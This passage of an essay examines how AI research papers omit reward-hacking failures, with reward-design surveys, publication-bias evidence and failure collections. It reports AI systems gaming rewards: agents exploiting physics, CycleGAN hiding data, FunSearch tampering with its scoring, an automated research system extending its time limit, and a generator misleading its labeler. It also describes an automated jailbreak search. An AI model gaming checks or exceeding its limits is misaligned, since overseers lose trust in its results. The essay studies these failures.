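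It is also debatable whether this was a failure. The plasma was stable, as the team wanted, and the objection concerned a requirement that nobody had written into the task. Dharna and colleagues put the case in their chapter on AI for science, and their summary of that chapter mentions it among the discoveries. Anyone counting only the cases in their reward hacking chapter would miss it.

### A search that fooled its own scorer

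*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) describes an automated search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. The system keeps an archive of promising prompts, mutates them and keeps the better versions, much like an evolutionary algorithm. The search therefore needs a way to judge which versions are better.

Samvelyan, who worked on both this project and SMAC, told Dharna and colleagues that the team first used a classifier to estimate the probability that the target model's response was unsafe, and the search optimized for a higher probability. Some of the prompts did get past the target model's safety training. But the search also produced text so unusual that the classifier labeled safe responses as unsafe. The prompts behind those responses got high scores, so the archive filled up with attacks that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that compares candidates with each other,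 which was harder to fool.

The failure was already in the original paper, although Dharna and colleagues label this account "new". An appendix to *Rainbow Teaming* presents an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component to see what it contributes. The researchers replaced their usual judge with the probability from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and compared the two versions. When they asked a different model, GPT-4, which attacks had succeeded, the Llama Guard version did worse. Its prompts were also of lower quality. The researchers concluded that the search had overfitted to Llama Guard's scores, which they called "indicative of reward hacking", citing the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) repeats the experiment and the conclusion, and adds that the Llama Guard version stopped updating its archive once it had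 maximized that score.

Readers could therefore learn about the failure in February 2024, two and a half years before the anecdote appeared. The ablation presents the scoring method as a variant of the finished system and leaves out that the team had started with this method and had to give it up. Only Samvelyan's account reveals that history.

For another research team, I would guess the history matters less than the comparison.

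The ablation identifies the classifier, the replacement and the check that exposed the problem, so others have enough information to avoid it. Unlike the anecdote, which is a recollection, it also rests on an experiment. GPT-4 is also only a stand-in for human judgment, but the search had not been optimizing against it.

### When the exploits were the result

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek project, released in 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues handled exploits differently. Two teams of agents played in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders earned reward for staying hidden and seekers for finding them, and the hiders got a head start.

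According to Dharna and colleagues, the hide-and-seek playground at first had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The team enclosed the playground and added a penalty for going too far outside it. After that, the agents developed the kinds of strategy the researchers had hoped for, such as hiders blocking doorways with boxes and seekers using ramps to get over walls.

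Then the agents found faults in the physics engine. Seekers climbed onto a box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter, because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't on the ground. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that let the ramps pass through the wall, so the seekers couldn't use them.

Baker and colleagues described the surfing and the vanishing ramps in their blog post and explained what made them possible. They were studying the strategies agents invent when they compete, so a surfing seeker was a striking example of their result, even though it relied on unrealistic physics. SMAC was supposed to measure how well agents coordinate in battle, and agents that left the battlefield did not help measure that.

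Even the hide-and-seek account is incomplete. The penalty for leaving the playground is on record, but seven years later Dharna and colleagues had to guess its purpose, writing that it was "presumably" a backup in case the agents escaped the new walls.

### Where each failure first appeared

Dharna and colleagues label 16 of their 26 anecdotes "new", but some of these are new accounts of failures that had already been published. Rainbow Teaming is one example, though others are clearer.

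CycleGAN translates images from one style to another. In experiments that Casey Chu and colleagues published in 2017, it had to turn an aerial photograph into a map and then back into the original photograph. A map has much less detail than a photograph, so some of the detail should have been lost. Instead, CycleGAN encoded that detail in the map as a faint pattern that people can't see. In one case, black dots on a white roof became plain gray on the map and then reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. The collection labeled this behavior new nine years after Chu and colleagues had reported it.

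The other example comes from NetHack. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, far better than the researchers had expected. They found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the agent's character hallucinate. Every monster on the screen then changed appearance at random at each step. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted this as success. Klissarov and colleagues had already reported the exploit in 2024.

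The table covers the 18 machine-learning failures in the collection. It leaves out five stories of outright success, an evolved radio circuit and two observations from tests of language models. "Unclear" means the collection doesn't establish whether an earlier account of the failure exists.

| Failure | Label in the collection | Earliest known appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Racing boat circles a lagoon for points | Public record | OpenAI blog post, 2016 |
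| Robot hand only appears to grasp an object | Public record | OpenAI blog post, 2017 |
| CycleGAN hides a photograph inside a map | New | Research paper, 2017 |
| Doom agent stops monsters from firing in a learned simulation | Public record | Research paper, 2018 |
| Hide-and-seek agents exploit the physics engine | Public record | OpenAI blog post, 2019 |
| Language model turns every story into a wedding party | Public record | Blog post, 2022 |
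| Tokamak controller strains the machine | Public record | Podcast interview, 2023 |
| Rainbow Teaming fools its classifier | New | Appendix to the original paper, 2024 |
| NetHack agent hallucinates the Oracle | New | Research paper, 2024 |
| The AI Scientist, an automated research system, extends its own time limit | New | Developer's web page, 2024 |
| StarCraft agents let enemy shields regrow | New | The 2026 collection, with a hint in *SMAClite* |
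| StarCraft agents let the game's AI fight | New | The 2026 collection, with a possible patch in the 2019 paper |
| PAIRED adversary favors one agent | New | The 2026 collection, with an apparent patch in the 2020 paper |
| FunSearch, a system that evolves programs, tampers with its scoring | New | Unclear; the 2023 paper has some details of the project |
| Pokémon agent watches animated flowers | New | Unclear |
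| Simulated humanoid slides along on its hips | New | Unclear |
| Minecraft agent earns reward for items it hasn't made | New | Unclear |
| Puzzle generator misleads its labeler with false comments | New | Unclear |

Twelve of these 18 failures are labeled "new", but at least four of the 12 were in print before 2026, and it is unclear whether another five were. The remaining three, the two StarCraft exploits and the PAIRED favoritism, are the most likely to have been unpublished until the collection appeared.

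The appendices of the original papers would be a sensible place to look for the unclear cases. A search for "reward hacking" would find the Rainbow Teaming ablation but miss the modified StarCraft units and the PAIRED adversary that could see only a clock. Those passages use ordinary technical language to describe what the researchers built, so only a reader who already knows what went wrong would recognize the changes as patches.

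## How much of reward design do papers report?

Two studies by overlapping teams asked researchers about the versions they had discarded. These studies are the closest thing to systematic evidence on unreported revisions.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning. Twenty-two of them (92 percent) had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They wrote a reward function, trained an agent on it, looked at the result, then changed the reward and retrained until they were satisfied.

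A designer may change a reward because the agent learns too slowly or not at all, so trial and error is not proof of reward hacking. The 92 percent figure means that almost everyone had earlier versions in which a specification failure could have occurred, but it doesn't show how many of those versions had one.

### Thirty people and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards. They recruited 30 participants from four US research universities: 17 PhD students, one postdoctoral researcher, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. The study used "expert" broadly, and having passed an in-depth class was enough to qualify. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud while working. Participants earned $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

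The Hungry Thirsty task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

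All but one of the participants added hints to their reward functions, such as a reward for not being thirsty, and 28 of the 30 tried more than one reward function. Participants tried 4.1 on average, so a typical participant discarded about three within an hour.

Only 47 percent of participants submitted a reward function that still expressed the task when food and water were in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, never eating. That earns 0.3 a step, whereas a trip to the food risks getting thirsty far from the water, at −1 a step.

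The recordings also give a rough idea of how often people revise a reward because they think it is wrong. About half of the participants pointed out an error in their reward function at least once before changing it. One, for example, decided that the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too large, because the agent would incur it on the way back to the water. These were perceived errors, and some may never have produced an exploit. An hour on a toy problem also differs greatly from months of work on a robot. Still, this figure is more relevant here than the 92 percent, because it separates corrections from general tuning.

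Discarded reward functions were sometimes better than the submitted ones. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 had earlier tried one that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward function that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

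Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. The designer tunes the reward to one set-up, and it may do badly in another. To see how common this could be, they trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task, ten times each, and ranked the functions by how long the agents avoided hunger. Then they changed either the learning rate or the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and ranked the functions again. The rank correlations between these lists ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the lists are unrelated.

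Some of that disagreement must be noise, since ten runs is not many, but the differences remained when Booth and colleagues reran the most extreme cases 1,000 times. One reward function led to about 13,000 steps without hunger over all of training with one discount factor, and about 94,000 with another. A team that copies a published reward function and changes the algorithm would therefore benefit from knowing how the original researchers arrived at the function.

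Booth and colleagues also revised their own experiment and reported the change. The first 12 participants struggled with a grid of 36 squares, so the remaining 18 got a grid of 16.

### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail, usually with help from those papers' authors. They then applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first five indicates a problem with the reward function, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

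| Sanity check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no safeguard against changing which behavior is best | 13 of 19 papers included hints; none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a safeguard |
| Preference order | A drive that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favors driving even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
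| Learnable loopholes | The trained agent behaves badly because the reward encourages it | No catastrophic cases, one milder one |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores something important, such as passenger comfort | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts the same outcome twice | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers tuned the reward until the agent did well | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
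| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem specification | 9 of 10 |

The preference check is simple arithmetic. The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives one point per meter of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for the worst possible damage to the car. Knox and colleagues calculate that, on a one-kilometer route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 501 points and a parked car earns 0.

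The risk check asks how many crashes a reward function would tolerate before it favored leaving the car parked. In the strictest case, a project on driving through crowds, a successful 40-meter trip scores about −31, a crash about −2,342 and staying parked −120. (Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash, but the project's reward formula gives the larger penalty, and so does working back from their result.) If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

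−120 = p × (−31) + (1 − p) × (−2,342).

This gives p ≈ 0.96, or about 25 successful trips for every crash, which is roughly one crash per kilometer. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

Knox and colleagues found hardly any loopholes, which is surprising given how flawed the rewards were. In the milder case, a racing car kept to the middle of the track when a better line was available, and its designers had disclosed this. Knox and colleagues suggest that trial and error would probably have caught any catastrophic loophole, and that the designers would then have tuned the reward to remove it. If so, the published papers show few loopholes because the failures happened earlier and went unreported.

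That is plausible, but they had no discarded reward functions to test it on. Another possible explanation is that a flawed ranking doesn't always produce an exploit. Under the CARLA reward, for example, a car that finishes the route earns about 1,003 points, so an agent still does best by finishing.

The papers also did not reveal how their authors had designed the rewards. Knox and colleagues learned about the trial and error through correspondence with eight papers' authors, and Knox confirms in his lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, that the authors shared it by email. Booth and colleagues nonetheless cite the driving survey as showing that all the surveyed publications "reported" trial and error. The difference matters here because something a researcher will readily explain in an email may still be missing from the paper. Even the final reward design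 was often described incompletely. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive.

### The best of ten

Unreported attempts can make a result look better than it is even if no agent exploits anything. Suppose a team tries ten equally good reward functions and reports the one with the highest success rate. Each measured rate equals the same true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the expected best result is

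true value + 5 × 1.54 ≈ true value + 7.7 points.

The 1.54 is the average maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. A method that really succeeds 60 percent of the time would therefore appear, on average, to succeed 67.7 percent of the time. The overstatement is 5.1 points with four attempts, about the average in the Hungry Thirsty study, and 10.8 points with 40.

Real reward functions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If their true success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's measured success rate is about 10.9 points above the group's average, and half of that lead is luck. Averaging ten independent runs for each reward function cuts the original 7.7-point bias to 2.4 points. Training the winner again and reporting only the new result removes the bias. A reader who sees only the winning reward function can't make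 any of these corrections without knowing how many others the team tried.

### Newer surveys and automated searches

Follow-up studies with practitioners have mostly tested tools. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) had 11 practitioners choose between ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) had 11 tune a reward from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Both studies examined whether a measure of agreement with an expert's preferences helps designers, not how many reward versions go unreported.

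The closest recent extension of the driving survey is Abuelsamen's *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which reviewed 113 methods for robot hands and compared papers with their code where researchers had released it. In eight cases the paper and the code gave different values or terms, and five of these differences were in the reward. One paper lists weights for errors in an object's rotation, but the released code sets those errors to zero and has the calculation commented out. Another project's code multiplies a penalty by zero, next to a comment that it is "currently disabled".

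A disabled penalty could be left over from an earlier version of the reward. But Abuelsamen draws no conclusions about intent and points out that people often tidy or update code after publication. For one of the eight papers, the author confirmed that the code was right and the paper's description was imprecise. So even the final reward function a paper describes may differ from the one that produced the results.

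Researchers can also miss an error in their own reward. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, audited their own simulation of electric cars choosing charging stations. For two of the agents, the code scaled the distance twice, which shrank the reward's detour penalty to about a ten-thousandth of its intended size. The simulation still ran normally and produced plausible numbers. Moumni and colleagues say an audit of one project can't show how common such defects are.

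Some papers do describe rewards that the researchers abandoned. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, with a reward based on how well they match human ones. The first version of the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. A later version also measured precision, but after long training the model repeated identical critiques. The researchers then told the system that scored the match to check for repetition first. The paper covers both exploits and the second patch in two short paragraphs.

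Language models now write reward functions too, which produces many more discarded versions and makes them easier to count. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several systems that use language models this way. In a typical search, a language model writes eight reward functions, the system trains an agent on each, and the results guide the next eight. After five rounds, the system has trained 40 agents and returns one reward function. In one real round, for a robot arm pressing a button, success rates ranged from 0 to 89 percent.

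These searches keep whatever scores well, so they can also select exploits. Two of the researchers watched clips of the trained agents and rated how natural the behavior looked. On a benchmark where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 agents earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters is a small panel, and both knew the purpose of the study, but people are unlikely to disagree about whether a robot should scratch that hard.

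The same researchers were unusually open about their own trial and error. They developed a new search method by trying 24 configurations, and they list each one with its change and result. They also checked for the selection effect by repeating their comparison without the seven tasks used during development, and their method still outperformed the published ones.

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that the researchers tried 50 candidate rewards for training a language model on math problems. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they could no longer tell their five largest combinations of rewards apart. They also audited the reward that seemed easiest to exploit and did not find the padded answers they had expected.

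An automated search could easily save every reward function it tries, but not all do. Eureka, an influential early system of this kind, saves its reward functions in a folder that its public code repository excludes. Abuelsamen found that nobody can use that repository to recover the reward functions behind any of Eureka's reported results, including the winning ones.

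## Why do researchers leave these failures out?

Hardly anyone has asked AI researchers this question directly. Lehman and colleagues gave two reasons from their own experience. Other researchers have measured how often scientists withhold unwelcome results, or studied why they don't publish null results (results that don't support the hypothesis). Their findings are useful here, but null results and patched failures go unpublished in different ways.

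### Distraction and surprise

Lehman and colleagues write that researchers often see an exploit as "a frustrating distraction" because it gets in the way of answering their original question. They add that surprise is subjective and fits poorly with the objective language of scientific papers. Many of them ran experiments whose failures went unpublished, so they are well placed to know. However, their explanation is a short passage in an introduction and isn't based on a survey.

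Readers can partly check the first reason. If researchers omit exploits for being off topic, they should report the ones that are on topic, and several of the cases above fit this pattern. Schoenauer's piles of rock and Baker's box surfing both helped make the point of the work that reported them. The PAIRED researchers reported the walled-off goal, which their method was meant to prevent, but not the favoritism. *Scaling Science* (2026) makes the related point that scientific papers in general organize evidence around a particular question. Distraction is therefore the best-supported explanation, although the cases supporting it are few and were not chosen at random.

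The convention against sounding surprised in scientific prose explains less, because a writer can report an exploit without sounding surprised. Sims did this when he explained why creatures had to settle before the test. The convention may have kept the somersaults out of his paper, but he still mentioned the falling.

### The file drawer

In 1979 Robert Rosenthal used the term "file drawer" for research that never gets published because the results were negative. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several attempts to measure the problem. Franco and colleagues tracked completed social science experiments and found that researchers had never written up roughly two-thirds of the null results. Fanelli examined more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines and found that the share reporting positive results peaked at 88.6 percent in 2005. Scheel and colleagues compared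 standard psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the outcome. They found positive results in 96 percent of 152 standard papers but only 44 percent of 71 Registered Reports. Selective publication may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

When a null result goes unpublished, the whole study is usually missing, whereas a patched failure is left out of a paper that reports a success. Suppose researchers test 100 treatments and half of them work. If they publish all 50 successes but only a third of the 50 null results, about 17, then 75 percent of the published studies report a success. Now suppose 50 robotics teams each patch two exploits, end up with a working robot and publish it without mentioning the exploits. The literature then includes all 50 studies but omits 100 failures.

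This makes patched failures harder to count. Franco's team could start from a set of completed experiments and see what became of each one, but there is no such list of discarded reward functions. Missing null results make a treatment look better than it is, but when a paper leaves out an exploit, its final result is often still accurate. The omission instead hides how easily a small change to the reward or the simulator could spoil that result.

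A guarantee of publication would not help much, because the 50 robotics teams already have papers that journals want. Registered Reports also require researchers to submit their plan before running the experiment, which might help more because a later change to the reward would show up as a departure from the plan. But according to *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), preregistration has not caught on in machine learning, partly because the field moves fast and researchers need to be flexible.

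The closest measured parallel to leaving out a patched failure comes from machine learning research that tries to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) compared two groups of published papers. One group was 76 papers that claimed to be faster than a standard method or to need less computation, and 80 percent of them made the comparison in the abstract. The other was a random sample of 60 papers that used physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than standard methods at this task. Only 8 percent of those compared speed or computation in the abstract, and only 12 percent did so anywhere in the paper.

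Here, as with a patched failure, the published paper omits the unfavorable result. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of biased reporting, but not proof. Their only basis for assuming that the second group knew its method was slow is that this was common knowledge. The group may have wanted its method to look good, or it may have thought the point too well known to repeat. But a patched exploit is usually known only to the team that saw it, so readers can't supply the missing information themselves.

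### Motives with less evidence behind them

Researchers may worry that an exploit will make their method look fragile. A reviewer who reads that the first three reward functions failed might conclude that the fourth works only because the researchers tuned it carefully. McGreivy and Hakim blame both good intentions and bad incentives for the bias in their field. People who hope to show that machine learning is useful are less interested in reporting where it isn't, and their careers may depend on it being useful.

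Nobody seems to have measured this worry in the case of patched rewards, and some of the evidence points the other way. Some designers told Knox and colleagues about their trial and error by email, so they can't have been determined to hide it. The PAIRED paper also includes an appendix of designs that performed badly.

The largest survey on a related question comes from the publisher Springer Nature, which questioned 11,069 researchers about null results. The most relevant answers are from 1,489 people who had obtained null results and thought them important to share, but had not tried to share them. As *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* reports, they could choose several concerns from a list:

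| Concern about publishing null results | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Journals are unlikely to accept them | 69% |
| Not knowing which journal to try | 52% |
| Fewer citations | 35% |
| No incentive | 32% |
| Reluctant co-authors | 25% |
| A poor impression on peers | 21% |
| Too much time | 20% |
| Embarrassment or a sense of failure | 16% |
| Harm to a career | 13% |

The top two concerns hardly apply to a fixed failure, because the researchers already have a paper to put it in. Embarrassment and reputational damage could still apply, but only a minority of these respondents chose them, though people may be reluctant to admit embarrassment in a survey. Nearly half of all respondents worked in medicine or biology, and the breakdown by field has no separate category for computer science.

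Lack of credit is a reasonable explanation for why so few people write a whole paper about a fixed bug. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists likely rejection, the time it takes to write up the work and the lack of citations as reasons why negative results seldom appear in AI, although it takes these reasons from research on science in general. These reasons don't explain nearly as well why a paper leaves out a single sentence about a fixed bug. The sentence that would disclose the dumping robot is 19 words long. But someone has to remember the failure when the team writes the paper, perhaps months later, and be sure enough of the cause to state it.

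Page limits are a weak explanation for the same reason. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, limits submissions to nine pages, including figures. That leaves little space for a detailed account of an abandoned reward, but enough for 19 words. The StarCraft and PAIRED papers also had appendices that described settings and rewards in fine detail, where the researchers could have mentioned the exploits.

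Hindsight bias may be a more important reason than the thin evidence for it suggests. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it. Although they wrote this to ask readers to be kind to researchers who had missed a loophole, and not to explain why failures go unpublished, the same bias could affect the researchers themselves. Once Krcah had seen a creature kick its foot into the air, the flaw in measuring the foot's height must have looked obvious, and few people publish what they think everyone knows. A study could test this by asking researchers to rate how obvious a loophole was and then showing the reward function to colleagues who had never seen the exploit.

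Companies can also have commercial reasons not to publish these failures. Editors and reviewers share responsibility with authors, though it is hard to establish how much each is responsible. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) points out that authors who hold back negative results may be responding to what editors prefer.

### What reviewers reward

Conference guidelines tell reviewers to judge significance, relevance and novelty. Karl and colleagues argue that a method's performance has become a stand-in for these qualities because it is easier to measure. If so, peer review also has a proxy problem, and researchers who leave out their failures are responding to it sensibly. Karl and colleagues did not test their argument with an experiment on reviewers, and they acknowledge that some of their own papers were rejected for uncompetitive results.

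Published abstracts are at least consistent with the idea that negative results are hard to publish. In a random sample from their field, McGreivy and Hakim found 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. The Springer Nature survey is more encouraging. Of 2,119 researchers who had submitted a paper based mostly or entirely on null results, 58 percent said that a journal had accepted their most recent one. Some had to keep trying, including a medical researcher who went to a dozen journals and had to make the paper sound less negative. Researchers who submit null results may also have stronger ones than those who don't, so the figure may overstate the chances for null results in general.

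### Places to publish a failure

Machine learning has had venues for negative results for years, though not all have lasted. Karl and colleagues mention an online journal with little recent activity and a 2011 special issue that had no successor. Workshops have done better. In 2020, the organizers of the workshop series I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB) opened a track for unexpected failures of new approaches. They preferred but did not require papers to explain the failure.

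For its 2026 workshop on language models at the ICLR conference, ICBINB asked for papers of up to four pages that described a problem, a solution from earlier research, the disappointing outcome and an investigation of the cause. Its list of possible causes included "mis-specified objectives (reward hacking)". It also accepted papers of up to two pages that only had to describe a challenge and a negative outcome, and this format would best suit a patched exploit. The workshop took place on April 27, and ICLR's program for *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* lists 36 groups of authors. NeurIPS's program for *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Better (ICBINB)*, an edition about AI in biology scheduled for December 11, 2026, lists about 30.

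The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) scheduled its seventh edition for October 2026. Its organizers invited papers on failures of evaluation metrics, unforeseen consequences in systems of agents, and methods that still produce what their designers optimized them to avoid. Workshops like this are active but small. By comparison, NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

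In 2026, NeurIPS introduced "Negative Results" as one of five contribution types that authors can choose in its main track, and warned that the bar for significance and originality would be high (NeurIPS, 2026). Its two example papers are a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and a study showing that the usual explanations for why neural networks generalize don't work. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that reporting a failed experiment isn't enough. The result must come with a deeper analysis, contradict a popular belief, and change how researchers approach an important question.

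The dumping robot would fail that last test because Russell and Norvig described it in 1995. Most patched exploits would fail it too, which is reasonable, since a conference can't publish a full paper on every bad reward function. All these venues also require a separate submission, and the workshops expect somebody to present it. That is a lot of extra work for a team that fixed the problem in an afternoon and has a successful paper to finish.

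Karl and colleagues suggest that ordinary papers include a short section on what the researchers tried without success, which would suit patched failures better. The 2018 paper on YOLOv3, a system for detecting objects in images, has one. Karl and colleagues don't want conferences to rate papers higher for including such a section, because that would be unfair to teams with nothing interesting to report and might tempt others to include "fake failures". For competitions, where the winners are certain of publication, they suggest asking the winners what they tried first. The organizers of a 2022 contest on counting animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras encouraged entrants to share surprising negative results.

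### The case for leaving fixes out

Researchers are right to leave out many of these failures. Debugging is routine, and people read a methods section to learn what works. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study tried about four reward functions in an hour, so a year-long project could produce hundreds. If researchers described them all, readers would struggle to find the two or three that matter.

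Lee wants more failures in print, but warns that a flood of careless failure reports could be worse than the present silence, and thinks a methodological mistake is worth documenting only if it is common enough for others to repeat. Lee also argues that language models make the flood easier to handle because they can search far more text than a person can. This is plausible, but Lee presents it as untested. *Scaling Science* cites a more concrete example: a model trained on records of chemical reactions, including failed ones, chose conditions that worked 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for human experts. This comparison doesn't show how much the records of failed reactions helped, because the experts differed from the model in many other ways.

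Another objection is that a negative result may only mean that somebody tuned the method badly or made a coding error. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results can also depend on lucky settings. A better reply for exploits is that a recording of a robot dumping dirt shows that the reward allows this behavior, whereas a null result doesn't rule out that the method would have worked with more effort.

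A fairer test is to ask what a reader needs to use the paper. In the table, "patch" means that a description of the final method is enough, and "failure" means that the reader also needs to know what went wrong. These judgments are debatable, and the PAIRED row assumes that the shared forces were the patch.

| Failure | To repeat the experiment | To trust the result | To change the design |
|---|---|---|---|
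| Sims's tall creatures fall over | Patch | Patch | Failure |
| StarCraft agents let the game's AI fight | Patch | Failure | Failure |
| PAIRED adversary favors one agent | Patch | Patch | Failure |
| NERO robots wiggle up the walls | Patch | Patch | Failure, if the game engine is the same |

People who defend leaving out these failures are right that readers don't need them to repeat an experiment. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that an excellent paper has enough information for an expert to reproduce the results, and a complete description of the patched version meets that standard. Readers usually don't need to know about the failure to trust the results either. For instance, once both agents receive the same forces, the PAIRED adversary can't push one harder than the other.

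The StarCraft case is different because the exploit would have raised the benchmark's win rate. Anyone testing a new algorithm on the benchmark would want to know that agents once won by handing over control, so they can watch for other ways of doing it. There is therefore a strong case for including a sentence about any exploit that would have raised a paper's headline result.

The organizers of the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP particularly want to hear about failed ideas that many practitioners would think reasonable to try. This is a useful criterion for choosing which failures to report to readers who plan to change the design. Rewarding a robot for each unit of dirt meets it, as does measuring a jump by the height of the lowest block. A mistyped reward that made the simulator crash does not, and these readers lose nothing if researchers leave it out.

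## How were the existing collections of failures made?

Some failures that researchers left out of their papers later appeared in collections. There are three main ones. Lehman and colleagues gathered stories from people who work with evolving programs and published them as a preprint in 2018 and in a journal in 2020. Victoria Krakovna, who researches AI safety at Google DeepMind, announced a running list in April 2018 in a short post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues released a sequel that extends the first collection to the rest of AI.

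The three collections are not independent searches for failures, because they overlap in authors and examples. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune led the first paper with Dusan Misevic, and they also co-wrote the 2026 paper. Krakovna took examples from the first paper for her list and is also an author of the 2026 paper.

| | Lehman and colleagues | Krakovna's list | Dharna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
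| Field | Evolutionary computation and artificial life | Any kind of AI | Mostly machine learning |
| Size | 32 stories | 30 examples at first, 62 in a later copy | 26 stories |
| Main source | The experimenters | Earlier lists, then a public form | The experimenters and the public record |
| Format | Article | Spreadsheet | Article, with a repository for additions |
| Open to new entries | No | Yes | Yes |

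### Where the stories came from

The idea for the first collection came from a suggestion Elizabeth Ostrowski made in a laboratory at Michigan State University, more than ten years before the journal version appeared. The organizers borrowed their method from Tim Taylor, who had issued an open call for material for an earlier article and made the successful contributors co-authors.

Lehman and colleagues sent their own call for submissions to digital evolution mailing lists. They report "over 90 submissions" in the preprint and 90 in the journal version. Both versions have 32 stories and 53 authors, because everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author.

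Lehman and colleagues call the 32 stories a "greatest hits" collection and give no other rule for choosing them. They thank the people whose anecdotes they could not include in the acknowledgments section of the paper. If each submission contained one story, the paper left out nearly 60. Readers can't tell how many of those were duplicates, how many were successes, and how many were failures as instructive as the published ones. A call on mailing lists would also have tended to miss people who had left the field.

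Krakovna merged several existing lists into one, including lists by the writer Gwern Branwen and the AI researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and invited readers to submit missing examples through a form. The list had 30 examples when she announced it, and the form later brought in 20 more. At that point she estimated that creating and maintaining the list had taken her about 10 hours, or 12 minutes per example. She credited the hard work of finding and summarizing the examples to the people who had made the earlier lists and those who used the form.

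Her spreadsheet has a column for who supplied each example. A copy saved in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. Fourteen cite Lehman and colleagues as either the supplier or the original source, which makes the first collection the largest single contributor to the second. Ten credit Branwen, alone or with others. Five credit Jan Leike, a co-author of Krakovna's 2020 post on specification gaming, and four came from anonymous users of the form.

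Dharna and colleagues looked for stories that nobody had written down. They circulated an open call through their own networks and on social media, asking for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also approached researchers who they thought might have a suitable story or who had already told them one, for example "over drinks at a conference". People who knew a story second-hand could send it in and say who might give a first-hand account.

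Approaching researchers directly is probably the most important difference in method. An open call depends on researchers remembering a failure, thinking it worth reporting and finding the time to write it up. Someone who has already told the story over drinks has remembered it and thought it worth sharing. But direct approaches favor the organizers' acquaintances and good storytellers.

Ten of the 26 stories came from public sources, including podcasts, blog posts and a tweet. In the acknowledgments, Dharna and colleagues thank 31 people for submitting anecdotes that they used. They don't give the total number of submissions, so, unlike with the first collection, readers can't work out what share was rejected.

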